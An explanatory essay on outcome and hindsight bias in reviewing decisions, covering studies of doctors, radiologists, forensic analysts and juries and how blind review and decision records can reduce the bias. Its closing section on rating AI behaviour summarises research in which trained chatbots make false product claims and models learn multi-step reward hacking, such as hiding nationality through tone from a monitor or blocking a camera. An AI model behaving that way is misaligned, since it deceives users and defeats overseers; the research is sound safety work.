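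| Case (intended quality of care) | Called the care adequate after a bad result | After no result | After a good result | Estimated chance of a bad result, after a bad result | After no result | After a good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache (excellent) | No significant difference | – | – | 8.0% | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% | 32.4% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% | 43.5% | 32.1% | 31.5% |
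| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% | 62.2% | 49.2% | 38.2% |

Because one group read no result, these figures separate blame for a bad result from credit for a good one, which Baron and Hershey's medical cases could not do. In the abdominal pain case, the bad result lowered the share of doctors who approved of the care by 40 percentage points, while the good result raised it by only 4. In the chest pain case, only 8% of doctors approved of the care when they knew no result, so approval had little room to fall. A bad result lowered it by 3 points, and a good result raised it by 16, tripling it.

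A hospital that hid only bad results from reviewers would therefore still excuse poor care when the patient recovered. Plaum and colleagues add that hospitals are less likely to investigate such cases, and recommend evaluating cases whatever their result.

The headache case showed no effect. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the bad result in that case is rare and that doctors recognised this whichever version they read. The four cases came from an earlier American experiment, *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments* (Gupta, Schriger and Tabas, 2011), in which 587 emergency physicians rated six cases. Some physicians read no results and the others read a mixture of good and bad ones. When the care was of middling quality, knowing the result moved the rating by about one step, such as from "average" to "good". It mattered less when the care was plainly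 good or plainly bad. Good results also raised ratings more than bad results lowered them, so the Dutch chest pain case fits this pattern better than the abdominal pain case does.

Choosing better reviewers would probably not solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues found no sign that a few physicians were responsible for most of the bias, and in the Dutch study a doctor's experience and specialty made no difference to the ratings. However, only about a fifth of the invited Dutch doctors took part, and they read much less than a real reviewer would. Plaum and colleagues think a full medical record might increase the bias, because it gives a reviewer who knows the result more places to look for early signs of that result.

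Reviewers' judgments also depend on how bad the result was. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. All the reviewers knew that the patient had been harmed, so the experiment has no foresight group. The results suggest that hiding the severity of an injury could help even when the injury itself can't be hidden.

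### Looking again at old X-rays

Breast cancer screening offers a good test of blind review on real cases. Some women are diagnosed with cancer after a normal screening X-ray and before the next one is due. Screening programmes call these interval cancers, and often have radiologists recheck the earlier X-ray to decide whether somebody missed the cancer. The X-ray has not changed, so the reviewer sees exactly what the original radiologist saw.

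In *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), six radiologists reviewed the earlier X-rays of 231 women with interval cancers from the Norwegian screening programme. For the blind reviews, the researchers mixed these with X-rays from 117 women whose cancer had been found by screening and from 373 healthy women. Radiologists working alone and blind judged that 46 of the 231 interval cancers (19.9%) had been missed. When they knew they were looking at interval cancers, they judged that 83 (35.9%) had been missed. The results were similar when radiologists worked together, at 23.4% for blind pairs and 33.8% for an informed panel.

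*Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) describes a smaller review in which radiologists looked for 59 interval cancers among 416 other X-rays, nearly all of them normal. They classed 12% to 15% of the 59 as missed, compared with 25% to 27% when the pile contained only interval cancers. Knowing that every woman had developed cancer may be enough to explain most of the difference.

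Two of the three sets of blind reviewers in Stockholm pointed to the wrong place on the X-ray almost as often as to the right one, a mistake that informed reviewers could not easily make. This suggests that some of the blind reviewers' correct answers were lucky guesses, and that even 12% to 15% could overstate how many cancers a careful radiologist should have caught.

Even a mixed pile contains a far higher share of cancers than everyday screening does. Almost half of the X-rays in the Norwegian pile (348 of 721) came from women with cancer. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) reports that the Norwegian programme finds about 56 cancers per 10,000 screenings, and that about 18 more appear before the next screening. A reviewer who expects cancer in every second X-ray will look harder than a radiologist who expects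 it in fewer than one in a hundred. The closest match to everyday screening is to slip old X-rays into the daily work without telling the readers. Houssami and Hunter describe a pilot study that did this. Readers who knew they were reviewing interval cancers flagged more of them than readers who did not.

Blind reviewers are not always more lenient than informed ones. Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024), in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, had five radiologists review X-rays from 110 women who later had a cancer diagnosis, mixed with 129 others. Working blind, they flagged 41 of the 110 (37.3%). They then looked at the cases alongside the later X-rays and called only 18 (16.4%) missed. However, the two reviews used different standards. In the blind review, a case counted as missed if two radiologists scored the site of the cancer at least 2 out of 5, where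 2 meant "probably benign". In the informed review, the cancer had to be obvious.

The blind reviewers had also given such scores to 43 of 90 X-rays from women without cancer (47.8%), so their scores were of little use in predicting who would develop cancer. Nobody could have known this if the review had left out those X-rays. A fair comparison should use the same definition of a fault in both reviews and include some cases that turned out well, to show how often reviewers object to decisions that did no harm.

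HealthDay's *Blinded Radiologists, Expert Witnesses Differ in Conclusions* describes a study that applied the method to a lawsuit. Expert witnesses in the case had named three findings that they said a competent radiologist should have reported. Semelka and his colleagues showed the images to 31 radiologists who knew nothing of the lawsuit or of what had happened to the patient. Nineteen found one of the two spinal fractures, but none found the other fracture or the 1 mm widening of the spinal joints. The radiologists were not careless, since 30 of the 31 identified every finding in another serious trauma case that had not led to a lawsuit. The expert witnesses also knew which side was paying them, so knowledge of the result may explain only part of the disagreement.

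Other evidence is weaker. According to the trade news site Health Imaging, Littlefair and his colleagues concluded that radiologists who knew the outcomes were significantly biased. But knowing the outcomes did not affect the share of abnormal cases they flagged or the share of normal cases they cleared, which are two standard measures of accuracy.

### Hiding the result in practice

A file cut at the point of decision contains everything dated before the decision and nothing dated after it. Screening programmes can do this by giving reviewers only the earlier X-ray. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes European guidelines for reviewing interval cancers, which call for reviewers to examine the screening X-ray first and the X-ray that led to the diagnosis afterwards.

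Other organisations need someone to handle the file before it reaches the reviewer. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, case managers take outside requests and pass the work to the analysts. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* calls such a system a precondition for testing analysts with disguised cases. According to Health Imaging's *AJR: Intrinsic flaws in malpractice process hurt rads*, Semelka made the lawsuit case look like ordinary work by sending it out with several others, and he paid each radiologist $100.

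Disguising a case can hide its outcome even from reviewers who know the event well. Gordon describes an exercise in which Israeli intelligence cadets estimate the chance of an attack from reports very similar to those available before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, altered just enough to hide where they came from. The cadets have studied that war as a famous failure to see the obvious, yet year after year they fail to predict the attack. Gordon heard this from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps, so the evidence is anecdotal. Inexperienced cadets might also miss signs that a seasoned analyst would have caught.

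A court can split a trial into stages so that the jury decides whether the defendant was at fault before it hears how badly the plaintiff was hurt. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, reports that the psychologist Hal Arkes and the law professor Cindy Schipani recommended this. He also cites mock trials run by Horowitz and Bordens in 1990, in which plaintiffs won less often when jurors decided on fault first, but received higher damages when they did win. Splitting a trial may therefore affect which plaintiffs receive damages more than it affects the total awarded.

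Fewer wins for plaintiffs do not prove that the verdicts were more accurate, because plaintiffs may have lost some cases they deserved to win. Jurors in a split trial also still know that an accident happened. Splitting hides the severity of the injury, which swayed Caplan's anaesthetists, but it does not remove the kind of hindsight bias that Kamin and Rachlinski found in their flood case.

Peters also objects more broadly to one-sided reforms. Some features of trials favour defendants, such as jurors' distrust of plaintiffs' motives, and these may already offset hindsight bias. If so, removing only the bias against defendants could make verdicts worse overall. He considers splitting trials one of the more even-handed reforms and wants researchers to test it before lawmakers turn to reforms that openly favour defendants.

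Forensic scientists face a similar problem when they see a suspect's fingerprint before studying the print from the crime scene, because they may then find the features they expect. In a method called linear sequential unmasking, the examiner studies the crime-scene evidence before the suspect's material. An expanded version puts all the information in order, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. As *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains, a handwriting expert would study the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

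*Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI laboratory moved towards working in a fixed order partly because it had wrongly matched a fingerprint to an American named Mayfield, and government inspectors had criticised the circular reasoning behind the match. This one mistake shows why the order could matter, but not how many errors a fixed order prevents.

Revealing information in a fixed order has an advantage over hiding some of it permanently, because the examiner eventually sees everything. She must, however, commit to an opinion at each stage. In an online experiment reported in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants judged whether gunshot deaths were suicides, homicides or something else. They gave one opinion after seeing either the autopsy findings or the circumstances of the death, and a second after seeing the rest, and could not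 change the first. An organisation that keeps both opinions can see how much the later information changed each reviewer's judgement.

Some scientific journals offer a format called the registered report. Reviewers judge the research question and planned methods before the researchers collect their data, so there is no result to leak. If the plan is good, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results.

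Most trials of "blinded" peer review hid the authors' names from reviewers, not the results. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools such trials and finds no clear effect. Review quality rose by 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.36, and the effect on rejection rates was equally uncertain. These figures therefore don't show whether hiding results improves reviewers' judgments. Registered reports also offer no direct model for reviewing an accident, because that review begins only after something has gone wrong.

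Knowing the answer makes a diagnosis look easier. In a 1988 experiment by Dawson and others, which Peters describes, physicians and medical students ranked five possible diagnoses for each of several cases. Among those who did not know the correct diagnosis, 30% ranked it first, compared with 50% of those who knew it and tried to answer as if they did not. A teacher who knows the answer may likewise make students think a good doctor would have seen it at once.

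In 1910, Massachusetts General Hospital introduced conferences at which a doctor reasoned aloud about a case he had not seen before, while someone else gave him the facts. *Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach* (Waliany, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes a revival of the idea at Stanford. Over three years, 170 medical students watched doctors work through real cases visit by visit, and neither the students nor the doctors knew the diagnosis.

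In a 2016 survey by Waliany and colleagues, students who took the course reported more improvement than others in understanding how doctors reach a diagnosis step by step. The survey measured only what students said about their own skills. On each of 14 questions, it compared 7 first-year students on the course with 11 others, and 22 second-year students with 24 others. Four of the 28 comparisons were significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. Students had also chosen to take the course, and we can't tell from their answers whether they became less prone to hindsight bias.

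### How the blind breaks

If a hospital reviews only cases that ended badly, reviewers can infer the result even when it is hidden. The Stockholm radiologists became harsher under these conditions. The remedy is to mix in cases that ended well, which takes time. To judge 59 interval cancers blind, the Stockholm radiologists had to read 475 X-rays, about eight times as many. The Norwegian review used a ratio of about three to one. A hospital whose reviewers need an hour per case might accept three to one, but probably not eight to one.

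A file can also contain clues to the result. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists read the screening X-ray before the later one to limit hindsight bias. But they were reviewing only interval cancers, and they could see the original readers' comments and marks. Clues are harder to remove from a written file, because doctors often add late notes about earlier events. Somebody who knows the result also has to prepare the file, and may unconsciously keep the facts that point towards it. Removing everything after a set date leaves less room for this than selecting what seems relevant, whether the file is a patient's notes or the transcript of an AI system.

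Reviewers may guess the result without any leak. Clinical trials have the same problem with assessors who are not supposed to know which treatment a patient received. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed 52 recent trials from leading psychiatry journals. The researchers said their assessors were blind to treatment in 44 of the trials, but described tracking or checking this in only 12. Some asked assessors to guess each patient's treatment. O'Keeffe points out that a correct guess does not prove a leak, because an assessor who sees a patient improve may assume that the patient had the new therapy.

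A reviewer who reads that doctors treated a chest pain patient badly may reasonably expect a bad outcome. In the Dutch study, doctors who weren't told the result put the chance of a bad outcome at 49.2%. To check whether reviewers are inferring the outcome from the care or from details that reveal it, an organisation can include cases with similarly poor care that ended well. If reviewers guess a bad outcome just as often for these, they are responding to the care.

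The few counts of how often blinding breaks come from neighbouring fields and vary widely. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Houston laboratory slipped 973 disguised test cases into its analysts' work from 2015 to 2018. The analysts recognised only 51 of the 901 cases they completed as tests, about 6%. The true figure may be higher, since an analyst who suspected a test and kept quiet would not be counted. In a small trial of physiotherapy after intensive care, *Improving physical function with physiotherapy assistants following intensive care unit admission (EMPRESS)*, blinded assessors carried out only half of the completed assessments, although the researchers had asked patients and their families not to reveal the treatment.

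A few leaks do little harm. Suppose that reviewers who learn the result show the full bias and the others show none. In the Dutch abdominal pain case, 84% of doctors approved of the care without a result and 44% after a bad one. If *q* is the share of reviewers who find out, then

share who approve = 84% − *q* × 40 points

With the Houston rate of 6%, the figure falls only to about 82%, so hiding the result still removes 94% of the bias. If half of the reviewers find out, the figure falls to 64%, and half of the bias remains. An organisation can keep *q* low by asking reviewers to report if they learn the result and reassigning their cases. O'Keeffe found this practice in 11 of the trials. In two, the researchers also recorded the assessments, so that a new assessor could rate an edited recording.

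Cost limits the method more than leaks do. Semelka considered panels of blinded readers the fairest way to settle what a radiologist should have seen, but Yee, in *AJR study finds holes in malpractice expert witness testimony*, quotes him calling them "impractical and naive" for real lawsuits, where the jury hears one expert from each side. The MPL Association's *Bias in Radiology Litigation* describes blinding as impractical for most medical records but well suited to radiology. It also cites an experiment by Robertson and Yokum in which mock jurors found experts more credible if they did not know which side had hired them. Lawyers may therefore have a reason to pay for some blinding, although hiding who hired an expert does not hide the patient's outcome.

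Some reviewers may also dislike working blind, because they risk getting the answer wrong in public. Waliany and colleagues list this pressure as one reason the old hospital conferences declined. Of the 15 Stanford doctors they invited, 12 agreed to take part, two had scheduling conflicts and only one objected to working blind.

The most serious drawback of hiding the result is that reviewers miss facts that come to light only afterwards. A post-mortem may reveal that a surgeon left a swab inside the patient. The operation notes would not mention the swab, so a reviewer who saw only those notes would approve of the surgeon's work. Hiding the result protects decision makers from unfair blame, but it can also shield people who left important facts out of the record. It therefore works best when the record is complete.

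*Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* recommends using both blind and informed reviews. A reviewer can rate the decision blind and hand in her rating before she learns the result and anything the investigation found later. She may then change the rating if she writes down the new fact that justifies it. The swab would justify a change because it shows what the surgeon did during the operation, but the patient's death would not.

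## If reviewers already know the result, does a record made beforehand help?

Reviewers often can't avoid knowing the result. An engineer who investigates a bridge collapse has seen the pictures, and jurors know that something went wrong because there is a trial. Three things can then stand in for the judgment a reviewer would have made without knowing the result: an estimate the reviewer made before hearing it, an expert's statement of how large the risk was at the time, and a view of what the decision maker was looking at.

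Kneer and Skoczeń tested the first two with the story of Ms Russel, the strawberry farmer who spends her flood budget on her workers' kitchens. They ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants in all. Four measured how much the result changed people's judgments, and the other six tested remedies, three with Ms Russel's story and three with a story about a driver.

### Estimating the risk before the result arrives

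In the first remedy experiment, 175 Americans read about Ms Russel and estimated the chance of a flood that year before they knew how the season ended. They then read an ending with or without the fatal flood, estimated the chance again, and rated her negligence, blame and punishment. People were randomly assigned to this group or to a comparison group of 169 who made no early estimate.

The table gives the gap between readers of the two endings, in standard deviations. The last two columns come from a later experiment, which had its own untreated group.

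| Rating | No remedy | Own estimate first | Expert's 5% figure | No remedy (later experiment) | Both endings shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood | .66 | .57 | .10 | Above .45 | Not significant |
| Chance as it looked to Ms Russel | .78 | .49 | .25 | Above .45 | Not significant |
| Negligence | .61 | .46 | .28 | Above .45 | Not significant |
| Blame | .70 | .56 | .38 | .94 | .48 |
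| Punishment | 1.18 | .83 | .63 | 1.22 | .44 |

All five gaps were smaller among people who had estimated the chance first, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. An early estimate may still help, because by a rough calculation an experiment of this size could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is nearly the whole gap for most of the ratings.

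In the second story, John tests a recently repaired car by speeding through an intersection on a usually deserted highway. In one ending he meets nobody, and in the other he hits a car and injures its driver. Here the early estimate worked a little better for probability and negligence, but the gap in blame was larger with the estimate (.68) than without it (.52). When Kneer and Skoczeń pooled the two stories, the early estimate significantly reduced the gaps in punishment and in how likely the harm had looked to the decision maker, but not the gaps in the objective chance of harm, negligence or blame.

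The effect was probably weak partly because nothing held people to their first answer. Someone who said 10% before reading about a flood could still say 30% afterwards. An organisation could hold reviewers to the first figure unless they name a new fact that justifies changing it. Courts could rarely do this, because jurors usually know about the harm before anyone can ask them for an estimate.

### An expert's figure, or both endings

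In the expert experiment, 169 people each read one ending and then learned that the case had gone to court, where an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The gaps in probability and negligence were no longer significant. The gaps in blame and punishment were still significant, but about half the size of those in the first experiment.

Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the expert's figure worked best of the three remedies. But the experiment had no untreated group, so they compared its results with those of people they had recruited separately. Even though they had just read the expert's figure, more than half of the participants put the chance of a flood above 5%. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that the remedy would work better if the figure were more prominent.

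The remaining remedy was to show people both endings and tell them which one had happened. Nobody had to write reasons, unlike in most tests of consider-the-opposite. Among 321 people, the remedy cut the gap in blame by about half and the gap in punishment by almost two thirds. In the driver's story, the gaps in probability, negligence and blame were no longer significant.

In the pooled results, the expert and the two endings both significantly reduced the gaps in probability, negligence, blame and punishment, and neither remedy was clearly better. The evidence for a reduction was slightly stronger for the expert on the two probability ratings, and for the two endings on negligence, blame and punishment. Showing both endings is also cheaper, since it adds one paragraph to a form. But other research on considering alternatives is mixed. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Visual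 Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, counted 18 judgments in five earlier studies. The bias fell significantly in ten of them and rose significantly in two, including one where people had to list many alternatives.

The experimenters stipulated that the 5% in the story was correct, but a real expert witness gives a figure after the flood and may show hindsight bias, as physicians did when they reviewed other doctors' care. In the United States and Britain the two sides choose the expert witnesses, whereas in much of continental Europe the judge can appoint them. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that because such a figure has so much influence, it should agree with the scientific consensus rather than with one judge's opinion. A figure written down before the flood would at least be free of the expert's hindsight.

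### Where the decision maker was looking

A reviewer can see something different from the decision maker in the same photograph because she knows where to look. Wu and colleagues studied this with blurred photographs, half of which contained a person, that slowly became clearer but never fully sharp. One group of students, the viewers, judged how likely each photograph was to contain a person. Other students, the evaluators, estimated what share of the viewers had reported a person. Both groups could earn up to $10 extra for accuracy.

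The first experiment had 97 viewers and three groups of 20 evaluators. One group saw the sharp photograph beforehand, one read whether it contained a person, and one was told nothing. Wu and colleagues compared photographs in which equal shares of the viewers had reported a person. Evaluators who had seen the sharp version gave estimates 35 percentage points higher when the photograph contained a person than when it did not. The difference was 18 points for those who had read the answer and 8 points for those who had been told nothing.

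Seeing the answer therefore distorted judgment about twice as much as reading it did. This suggests that an investigator should describe an accident to reviewers in words and withhold the footage until they have rated the decision.

Wu and colleagues' second experiment tracked the eyes of 31 new viewers and 19 new evaluators. Among photographs of people, the bias was larger in the quarter where the two groups differed most in where they looked (95% interval 10 to 17 points) than in the quarter where they differed least (2 to 10 points). Evaluators who knew where the person stood probably looked there, while the viewers were still searching the rest of the picture. Photographs without people showed no such pattern.

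In the third experiment, 34 evaluators judged half of the photographs in the usual way, then the other half with moving dots that marked where earlier viewers had looked. For photographs with people, their bias fell from 6.7 points to 3.2, or by 52%. Another 37 evaluators judged both halves without the dots, and their bias also fell, from 7.9 points to 6.3, or by 20%. The difference between the two reductions was not significant (*p* = .20), so the dots may account for only part of the improvement.

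The evidence on accuracy is stronger. The average size of the evaluators' errors fell significantly more with the dots than without them. Evaluators who suspect they are biased can lower all their estimates, which corrects the average but makes some individual estimates worse. The dots may have helped evaluators recognise which photographs had misled the viewers. The dots had no significant effect on photographs without people.

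In an article published by Caltech, Wu argues that a fair judgment needs a record of how people looked at a scene as well as what was in it. Few workplaces track eye movements, but many could keep a list of the documents, pages or alarms that a decision maker opened. Such a list would stop a reviewer from assuming that somebody read a warning just because it was in a 400-page log, but it would not show whether they should have read it. Wu and colleagues also point out that people may look at different things if they know they are being recorded.

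### What a decision record should contain

A decision record combines the three substitutes, since it holds an early estimate, the author's grounds for it and a note of what she had seen. It is necessary partly because people remember their estimates poorly. In the memory experiment by Hell and colleagues, students recalled only about 35% of their estimates exactly after one week. Without a reward for accuracy, their memories moved further towards the correct answer if they had learned it just before recalling the estimate than if they had learned it a week earlier. In an accident inquiry, people interviewed soon after the failure about an estimate they made months ago are in the same position as the students who had just learned the answer.

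A written forecast corrects both hindsight and memory errors unrelated to the result. According to *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1994), a book on errors of judgment, people's tendency to give answers nearer the middle of a scale can distort a remembered forecast at least as much as hindsight does. Somebody who wrote 5% might remember 15% even if nothing had gone wrong.

A record made beforehand is not enough if reviewers don't read it. In a 1987 experiment by Davies, people read descriptions of psychology experiments, and half of them noted down their thoughts, especially reasons for each possible result. Hell and colleagues report that two weeks later, making notes had not reduced hindsight bias. But Wu and colleagues report that the bias did fall when people could see their earlier notes as they judged. The study was small, and participants read their own notes, so another person's notes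 may help less. It still suggests that reviewers should have the record open while they rate the decision.

Suppose that the manager of a food warehouse has to decide in March whether to replace an old freezer compressor at once or wait for the planned maintenance in September. Her record could look like this:

| Entry | What the manager wrote on 3 March |
|---|---|
| Options | Replace the compressor now, or wait until September |
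| Probabilities | 5% chance that it fails before September |
| Costs | £4,000 extra to replace it now; £30,000 of spoiled food if it fails |
| Information available | It passed an inspection in February; 2 of 40 compressors of this model and age failed within six months |
| Information not seen | The manufacturer's latest service notice |
| Reasons for the choice | Waiting costs £1,500 on average (5% of £30,000), which is less than £4,000 |

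The probability has to be a number, because a reviewer who knows about a failure can read "low risk" as 5% or as 30%. The manager should write the record herself, since only she knows which options and facts she considered. She should write it before she acts, because a note she writes after the compressor fails is a hindsight judgment, even if she is honest. She should add later information as a new dated entry instead of editing the old one.

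### A 5% risk that came true

The compressor fails in June. The failure alone doesn't show that the 5% estimate was wrong, because about one in 20 risks of that size should come true. The reviewer can check how often the manager's other 5% risks have come true. If the manager has recorded 60, about three should have ended in failure. Four would be no cause for concern, but 12 would almost never happen by chance and would mean that the manager habitually underestimates risks.

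The next question is how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision. Waiting was the cheaper choice on average as long as the chance of failure was below

£4,000 ÷ £30,000 ≈ 13%

So the reviewer only has to ask whether the information available in March pointed to a risk above 13%. She does not have to settle whether the true figure was 5% or 10%. Even if hindsight has raised her own estimate to 10%, she should still approve of the decision to wait.

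Suppose the service notice put the six-month failure rate for old compressors of this model at 15%. If the manufacturer sent it to the manager in February, she should have read it before deciding in March, and it would have tipped the decision towards replacement. If the manufacturer published it in May, it has no bearing on that decision, although the reviewer could still ask why she did not reconsider then.

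Finally, the reviewer should look for options missing from the record. A £300 vibration sensor might have given enough warning to save the food in half of all failures, which would have saved £750 on average. Such ideas come easily after a failure, and the reviewer can guard against this by checking whether sensors would have been worth buying for all 40 compressors. They would have cost £12,000 and, with two failures, saved £30,000 on average. The manager's estimate and her choice between the two listed options were sound, but she should have considered a sensor. The same criticism would apply if the compressor had run until September.

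### How a record can mislead

A precise figure can make a weak estimate look reliable. The manager's 5% is based on two failures among 40 compressors, which is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 17%. The top of that range is above 13%, the rate at which she should have replaced the compressor. A reviewer who sees only "5%" would miss this, so the record should include the data behind each estimate. For an important decision, a colleague with no stake in it could also write down an estimate without seeing the manager's.

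People who expect a reviewer to read their records may also write them to protect themselves. The manager might put 1% to make waiting look safer, or list every conceivable danger so that she can later claim to have warned of whichever one occurred. Organisations can discourage this by scoring all the records, including those of decisions that turned out well. Wu and colleagues used a quadratic scoring rule to reward their viewers for stating what they really believed. In one version, the penalty for an estimate *q* is

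(1 − *q*)² if the event happens, and *q*² if it does not

Suppose the manager believes the risk is 5%. Her average penalty is 0.0475 if she writes 5%, 0.0491 if she writes 1% and 0.07 if she writes 20%. Honesty gives the lowest penalty, but writing 1% barely raises it. The rule therefore does little to discourage understating small risks, which may matter most in accident reviews. Counting how many of her "1%" risks come true is a clearer check, but it takes hundreds of records, because even true 5% risks would produce only about five failures in every hundred.

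## Should people who rate AI behaviour see what it led to?

Developers use ratings of an AI system's behaviour to change the system. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person or another AI model compares two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. The developers use thousands of these choices to build a reward model, a program that predicts which output a rater would prefer. They then adjust the system until its outputs score well on the reward model. If the raters share a mistaken preference, the system learns to satisfy it.

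Raters can learn the results of an AI agent's work from its transcript (the stored log of its inputs, reasoning text, actions and tool results), which often ends with a success message or a list of passed tests. Other results may emerge later, such as a user's complaint after a week or serious harm that comes to light only after months. Raters give approval-time feedback when they judge an action before knowing its consequences, and hindsight feedback when they have seen the consequences or a simulation of them.

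The experiments on doctors and auditors suggest that people giving feedback in hindsight would penalise bad luck and reward good luck. In January 2025, two groups of AI researchers published opposite recommendations on whether to use feedback given in hindsight, though neither group was mainly concerned with luck.

### Misleading outputs at approval time

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that feedback given before the outcome is known rewards a system for making people expect a good outcome. For example, a shopping chatbot can claim that a television has features it lacks, and a customer who expects to enjoy the television will rate the conversation highly.

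Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, only the chatbot had access to a table of prices and features for three products. The customer needed one feature, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask about it before buying a product or leaving. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and rated the service. In standard training, it rated the service straight after the conversation. In the alternative, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, it was first shown whether the chosen product met the customer's need.

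Liang and colleagues scored the benefit to the customer separately from the customer's satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product,

benefit = price of the cheapest suitable product ÷ price paid

They also recruited 200 people online to shop with a chatbot trained in one way or the other. Each person rated the service before and after learning whether the purchase was suitable, and buyers could then return it.

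| Measure | Chatbot trained on ratings given before the result | Chatbot trained on ratings given after it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: benefit | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: satisfaction before the result, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: satisfaction after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

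Before the result, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so their ratings gave no sign that one of them was misleading customers. The simulated customers were happiest with the chatbot that served them worst. (The two halves of the table come from different underlying models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.)

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated results are safe to train on because nothing the chatbot says can change them. For example, it can't change whether a television has 8K resolution. The simulation also need not be very good, since the benefit was still positive, at 0.12, when the small model behind the chatbot simulated the results itself.

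The method fails when the rater sees only part of the result. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings presented a suitable $950 dishwasher as the only option, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer bought the $950 dishwasher, found that its racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain. The purchase scored 0.81, and a rating based on it would have rewarded the chatbot for not mentioning the cheaper one.

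There is also little evidence that the simulated raters behave like people. Liang and colleagues compared them with the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and the two agreed every time. That result could occur even if the true rate of agreement were only about 70%.

The experiment could not have revealed outcome bias, because luck played almost no part in it. When a customer bought an unsuitable television, it was usually because the chatbot had said something false or left something out, so the result was good evidence about its conduct. A television that broke down after honest advice would not be, but the study had no such cases. The raters also lacked the table of features, which already existed when they gave their approval. With it, they could have caught the false claim without waiting for the purchase. Liang and colleagues did not test giving raters the table, which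 would have shown whether they need to see results or only need better information.

### Strategies that nobody notices

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worry about a different problem. A system trained on results can learn a plan that takes several steps, earns a high reward and does something its developers would not want, without any rater noticing. They call this multi-step reward hacking. Their remedy is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. It changes what the system learns to maximise at each step:

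ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The overseer is the person or program that supplies the rating. It approves a step according to how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, and must not base its approval on what the step led to. The system can still make long plans, but only ones that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

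Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and another when its code passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which its code could pass even though it was often wrong. MONA used the same rewards, but the reward for the code could not affect how the model wrote the tests. The model earned less reward than under ordinary training, but its code did better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

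In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues made up the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It presented a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but described the same figures as a cause for concern when the applicant was English. The monitor did not detect this. Changing the nationality on an otherwise identical application sharply reduced the accuracy of the ordinary model's decisions but did not affect the MONA model's.

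The third setting was a simple grid game in which the agent was meant to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. Agents that planned far ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and scored twice, but those trained with MONA did not. Even when Farquhar and colleagues added large random errors to the approval, the agent could learn the task without cheating if they let it plan a suitable number of steps ahead. This is encouraging because human raters' predictions are bound to be rough.

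The experiment most relevant to this dispute used the loan applications again. This time, a frozen copy of the model finished each task, and approval for the rewritten application depended on the resulting decision. Rating the step by this simulated result was enough to bring the cheating back, even though the system still optimised one step at a time. The model doing the rewriting learned to use a tone that influenced the frozen copy.

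However, MONA cannot prevent cheating that takes only a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that simply returns the expected answers. A MONA system will also miss good strategies that its overseers cannot recognise. For example, it would be difficult or impossible for such a system to learn AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can usually detect and correct their cheating. They developed it for systems that may become too capable for developers to do this.

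### Where the two proposals conflict

In a direct reply to Liang and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues describe flattery as a single-step problem that hindsight ratings may address but MONA does not. They argue, however, that hindsight ratings make multi-step cheating possible. For very capable future systems, they would keep approval-time feedback and help raters spot misleading outputs by means other than hindsight.

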